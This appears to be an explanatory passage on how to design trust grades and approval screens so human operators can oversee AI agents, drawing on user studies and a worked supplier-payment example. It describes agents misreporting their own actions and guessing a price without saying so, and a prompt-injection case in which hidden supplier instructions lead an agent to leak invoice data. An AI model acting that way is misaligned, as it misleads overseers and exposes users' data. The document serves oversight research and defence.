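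## The case for a grade with detail behind it

The third position on trust scores resembles the FHA's 2019 compromise. A grade may sort agents or actions into those that need attention and those that probably don't, but the operator must be able to reach the evidence behind it in one step. Some facts, such as the worst thing an agent has done, should also stay outside the grade, because an average would hide them.

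If this position is right, people who have both a grade and its details should make better decisions than people who have only one. The evidence for that is mixed.

### Ho's proposal and a test with patients

Ho wanted cities to keep simple restaurant grades but publish the full data behind them. Health departments would release every violation, its points and a code for the inspector, in a form computers can read. Most diners would never open these files, but Ho expected websites such as Yelp to turn them into something useful, and researchers to use them to check how well inspections worked.

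The card in the window would also show, at a minimum, the share of restaurants with each grade, so diners in San Diego would have learned that 99.9 per cent had an A. It could also give the restaurant's chance of getting an A at a future inspection. In New York, where past scores barely predicted later ones, that chance would probably have been similar for most restaurants, so diners could have seen how little the letters meant.

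Both additions would suit AI agents. A stated chance of failure would also let a company check whether its agents fail as often as predicted. But Ho warns that a clear label cannot fix a faulty inspection system. A clear grade cannot fix a faulty test of agents either.

In *Improving Patients' Choice of Clinician by Including Roll-up Measures*, Cerully, Parker and colleagues (2019) compared the three positions almost directly, although with doctors instead of agents. They randomly assigned 550 people to one of three versions of a website with quality scores and asked them to choose a doctor.

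| | Summary scores only | Details only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose a doctor whom others outperformed | 23.4% | 36.3% | 25.6% |
| Made a choice that conflicted with their own priorities | 45.6% | 51.2% | 47.5% |
| Average number of actions on the website | 10.5 | 14.9 | 19.2 |

People who had only the details made significantly worse choices than people who had only summary scores or had both. Those who had both chose no better than those with summary scores alone, and took almost twice as many actions. The experiment therefore supports giving people a summary, but it doesn't show that adding details improves their choices. It is most relevant to deployment, where a company compares several candidates, as the participants did when choosing a doctor from a list. It is weaker evidence about interventions, which require people to notice that something is going wrong.

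*Let Consumers Drill Down to Components of Roll-Up Scores*, a guide from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, refers readers to this experiment and recommends showing details in layers. If a score has only four or five parts, people can see them all at once. A score with more parts should open first to a few categories, then to the measures in each. The twelve measurements of agent reliability that Rabanser and colleagues group into four dimensions would fit this pattern.

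No published experiment seems to have given operators of AI agents a score, a profile or both and then measured their interventions. The closest studies vary how much of an agent's work people see, or give them a one-word rating of a robot.

### Three studies of a computer-use agent

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, published in February 2026, reports three Microsoft Research studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, operates a web browser and produces a trace, a step-by-step record of its plans, actions and screenshots.

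In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and reviewed the ordinary trace, which they found long and repetitive. They missed small errors that mattered. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent had guessed the price of a child's ticket after failing to find it, and only three participants noticed. A full trace is also little help when the agent misreports what it did. In another task, a participant read in the trace that the agent had added three items to a pizza order, but it had added only two.

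The second study tested three shorter designs, which the researchers prepared by hand:

- a flowchart of the agent's main steps
- a short explanation of the answer, with links to screenshots
- a specification, which listed what a correct answer required and what the agent had assumed

Participants saw two wrong answers and one right answer with each design, and had to judge whether each answer was correct.

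| Design | Accuracy on wrong answers | Accuracy on right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 390 seconds |
| Linked explanation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

People often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's approach seemed reasonable, and the flowchart drew attention to the approach while hiding mistakes in individual steps. However, each design was used with different tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the differences.

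For the final study, the researchers combined the specification with the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking a requirement opened the relevant steps and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers were wrong.

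The researchers report the results as effect sizes, which are the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual results vary. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. For example, participants who correctly identified a wrong answer took an average of 271 seconds with the ordinary trace and 230 with the new interface. Dividing the 41-second difference by a standard deviation of about 62 gives 0.67, which a correction for small samples reduces to 0.65. The minus sign in the table means that the new interface was faster.

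| | Ordinary trace | New interface | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to identify a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 |
| Accuracy on all answers | 73% | 77% | 0.18 |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 |

The accuracy figures correspond to 35 correct judgements out of 48 with the ordinary trace and 37 with the new interface. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each design. Accuracy was higher with the new interface only because nobody rejected a right answer, which had happened twice with the ordinary trace. The new interface also made participants more confident about the 11 wrong answers they missed.

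These effects are uncertain because there were so few participants. The 95 per cent confidence interval for time runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so the new interface might not be faster. The interval for confidence runs from 0.01 to 1.88.

The researchers suspect that the green ticks contributed to the false confidence. They based the ticks on the agent's own account, so a requirement the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got a tick. The ticks were in effect small grades, and they could reassure people just as one large grade would. Adding detail to a grade is therefore not enough if the detail consists of more verdicts from the same source.

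### How much of an agent's history to show

Better organisation can help people find facts. In *AgentGUI* (2026), eight people answered questions about what an agent had done, such as which files it had produced. They were faster with a structured display than with a standard one, and got 93 per cent of the answers right instead of 80 per cent. But they knew what to look for, whereas an operator often has to work out which fact matters.

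*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests whether extra detail helps people decide on an agent's requests for approval. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's rule.

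Eighty unpaid volunteers, 20 for each of four displays, judged 12 requests each. Half of the requests were unsafe.

| What people saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's instruction and a log of events as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
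| The same facts, organised around the action's effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The last display showed, in plain words, that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent would send it to the auditor. People had to decide for themselves whether this broke the instruction.

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Organising them around the effect may have helped further, but the evidence is weak. After statistical adjustment, unsafe approvals were 7.9 percentage points lower than with the log, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. The study had 120 unsafe requests per display, which was too few to settle the question. Reliably detecting a fall from 32.5 to 24.2 per cent would take about 450, even if every decision were independent. The new display also gave no advantage when the problem depended on a chain of several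 steps, as people approved 7 of 30 such requests with either version.

More detail also took time and led people to refuse more safe requests. Suppose operators behaved as these volunteers did, but only one request in 1,000 was unsafe. Over 100,000 requests, replacing the short description with the last display would stop about 31 more unsafe actions, but it would also block about 5,800 more safe ones and take about 470 more hours. This is a good reason to keep sorting requests in some way, so that operators see the full detail only when it is likely to matter. The sorting should rate the action, as a likelihood alarm does.

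Many people seem to want to check an AI even when they trust it. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026), participants could verify an AI's work, reject its help or delegate fully. They verified or rejected in 79 per cent of the trials in which they reported high trust. But choosing to check does not ensure that people check well, as the silent defects in the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues showed.

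### Robots that rate themselves

The best evidence for a simple rating comes from a study of people working with a robot. In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022), 155 people guided a simulated robot across a mostly hidden map with craters. They could let the robot drive, take control or abandon the task. They lost five bonus points if the robot fell into a crater, three if they gave up and 0.1 for each move they made themselves, so they had reason to step in only when the robot needed help.

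For some tasks, participants first saw one of five ratings, from "very bad" to "very good". To produce an informed rating, the robot simulated the task 100 times and compared how often and how far its results exceeded or fell short of a minimum. Participants had significantly fewer failures with informed ratings than with no rating, but they abandoned more tasks. They also drove the robot themselves more when the rating was poor.

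This shows that one label can improve interventions. However, the label predicted how the robot would do on the map ahead, whereas a trust score usually summarises an agent's past work. Some participants saw random ratings, and people tended to follow ratings whether or not they were accurate. Participants could not see the simulations behind the label, so the experiment cannot show whether more detail would have exposed the bad ratings. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024) cites other controlled studies of these ratings, including one with a physical robot.

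A rating made before a task can also go out of date. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2024) addresses this with a robot that rates itself again when something surprises it. For each observation, the robot adds up the predicted probabilities of all the outcomes less likely than the one it observed. Suppose it predicts that it will end up in one of four places, with probabilities of 60, 30, 8 and 2 per cent. If it ends up in the third, only the fourth was less likely, so the result is 0.02, which indicates a very surprising outcome. The robot does this for every measurement its designers chose to monitor and uses the lowest result. If that falls below a threshold, it runs new simulations and updates its rating.

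The method responded to unexpected events in tests with simulated and real robots. There was also a demonstration with a human supervisor, but no controlled trial of whether the method improved people's decisions. A software agent could use a similar trigger, such as a tool returning an unexpected result.

### What a display should preserve

A single grade can hide at least eight things that an operator may need to know. No experiment seems to have tested any of them separately on people supervising AI agents, so the case for most of them is inferred.

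| What to preserve | Evidence that showing it helps |
|---|---|
| Worst case | Inferred |
| Amount and age of the evidence | Inferred, although pilots did better with up-to-date information |
| Range of tasks tested | Inferred |
| Trend | Inferred |
| Reason for the grade | Partly tested, with mixed results |
| What nobody has checked | Tested only together with other features |
| Whether the action can be undone | Inferred |
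| Time left to act | Inferred |

**Worst case.** Agents P and Q had the same average score despite very different losses, and Rabanser and colleagues kept safety out of their overall average for a similar reason. Operators may also be bad at spotting the worst failures. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, asked 73 experienced users about ways that agents fail, and the failures they considered most severe were also the ones they thought hardest to notice. The worst failure so far may understate the danger, especially for a new agent, so a display should also show the greatest harm that the agent's permissions allow.

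**Amount and age of the evidence.** An agent that failed once in 50 actions and one that failed 100 times in 5,000 both have an observed failure rate of 2 per cent. The first agent's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 11 per cent, while the second's is probably between 1.6 and 2.4 per cent. Old evidence may describe an earlier version of the agent. The pilots in McGuirl and Sarter's experiment did better with continually updated information, but nobody has tested whether operators also do better when they are shown the age of a score.

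**Range of tasks tested.** Zhu and Cai (2026) argue in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that a test result applies to a whole system: the model, the software around it, the environment it acts in and the user it acts for. An agent that reliably pays domestic suppliers may therefore fail with foreign ones, or after the payment software changes. Zhu and Cai recommend giving an agent more power only where there is evidence that people or software can detect its failures and recover from them.

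People may not notice when an AI's performance declines. In *CRiDiT* (2026), a test of a system that tracks both an AI's performance and its users' trust, participants left their trust unchanged on 16 of the 25 occasions when performance got worse. A fixed warning had almost no visible effect. The study did not randomise when people received prompts, so it could not isolate the prompts' effects. A brief alert when the trend changes might work better than a permanent trend arrow, but this also needs testing.

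**Reason for the grade.** The Microsoft and Hossain studies suggest that the kind of reason matters. An operator can check a fact such as "the attachment came from raw invoice rows", but a green tick is just another judgement to accept. A useful reason for a lower grade would be that four of 40 payments to new accounts were wrong, with a link to those payments.

**What nobody has checked.** Dissanayake and colleagues conclude from their coding experiment that people need help to recognise when their evidence cannot support their conclusion. Microsoft's participants liked seeing what the agent had failed to find, but the interface that included this did not help them catch more errors. Hossain and colleagues' monitoring software has a separate result for "unknown", so it does not treat missing evidence as a sign of safety. It still missed 13 of 120 violations in a separate test, so the absence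 of a warning does not prove that an action is safe.

The detail behind a grade should include whether the action can be undone. If a mistake is easy to reverse, the operator can approve quickly and check later. Salerno and colleagues conclude from their interviews and survey that permission requests should make reversibility clearer, but they did not test a new design. The information should come from the software that would reverse the action, because an agent could be wrong about whether a backup exists. The file system built by Zhong and colleagues goes further by making many file changes reversible.

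**Time left to act.** Half of the volunteers who saw the fullest display in the approval experiment took longer than 33 seconds to decide. An operator with ten seconds would need a much shorter display or a way to pause the action. The operator also needs to know what will happen if nobody responds. Waiting is usually safer for a payment, but not for a half-finished database migration.

The approval experiment also supports showing the exact action, the user's original instruction and the relevant history, none of which are on this list. The evidence for these three is better than for most of the eight, so an approval screen should include them too.

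### A sample display

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers, and the agent asks to pay 2,400 dollars to a printing firm called Marlow Print. The operator first sees this:

| | |
|---|---|
| Grade | B, like 9 of the company's 14 agents. About 1 in 200 proposed payments is wrong. |
| User's instruction | "Pay approved invoices to the suppliers' own accounts." |
| Action | Pay $2,400 to Marlow Print, account ending 4471. |
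| Relevant history | The account number came from an email today. The supplier file lists an account ending 2093. |
| Not checked | Nobody has confirmed the new account with Marlow Print. |
| Can it be undone? | No, not once the bank has sent the money. |
| Time left | 3 hours. The payment will wait if nobody responds. |
| Worst case | The agent once sent $18,500 to a false account. It can pay up to $20,000 at a time. |

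Clicking on the grade opens the agent's record:

| | |
|---|---|
| Reason for the grade | 6 wrong payments, 4 of them to new accounts. |
| Evidence | 1,200 proposed payments over 60 days, including those that operators refused. The latest was yesterday, and 150 came after the last model update. |
| Range tested | Domestic suppliers only. 40 of the payments were to new accounts. |
| Trend | 1 wrong payment in the first 30 days and 5 in the last 30. |

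If the operator saw only the grade, approving the payment would seem sensible. At a failure rate of 1 in 200, a payment of this size loses 12 dollars on average, while phoning the supplier costs perhaps 25 dollars in staff time. The recent trend would not change that. If the agent proposed 600 payments in the last 30 days, five errors would imply an average loss of 20 dollars, still less than the cost of the call. The trend is also weak evidence, because a split at least as uneven as five to one would happen by chance about 22 per cent of the time.

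The account number gives the operator a reason to look further, because the instruction allows payments only to suppliers' own accounts and nobody has established whose account this is. The operator opens the record and sees that 4 of 40 payments to new accounts were wrong. At that rate, the average loss is 240 dollars. With only 40 payments, the true failure rate could be as low as 3 per cent, but the average loss would still be 72 dollars. Even that is enough to justify the call, and the operator has time to make it.

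The operator calls the number in the supplier file, because the one in the email could belong to a fraudster. Suppose Marlow Print says it has not changed its account. The operator refuses the payment and then has to decide whether to change the agent's permissions. Salerno and colleagues recommend that software distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach, so the display should offer both options. The operator blocks all payments to new accounts until a person has confirmed the details. The agent keeps its other permissions, because only two of its other 1,160 payments were wrong.

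The display should take the account number's history from the email and payment systems' own records, because an agent misled by a false email might report that the account was correct. If those records are missing, the display should list the origin as unknown.

Reading all this for each of the agent's 20 payments a day would soon become tedious. The company could instead let the agent pay existing accounts automatically, up to a limit, and show the full display only for new accounts, which come up about twice every three days. It would still need to audit a random sample of the automatic payments.
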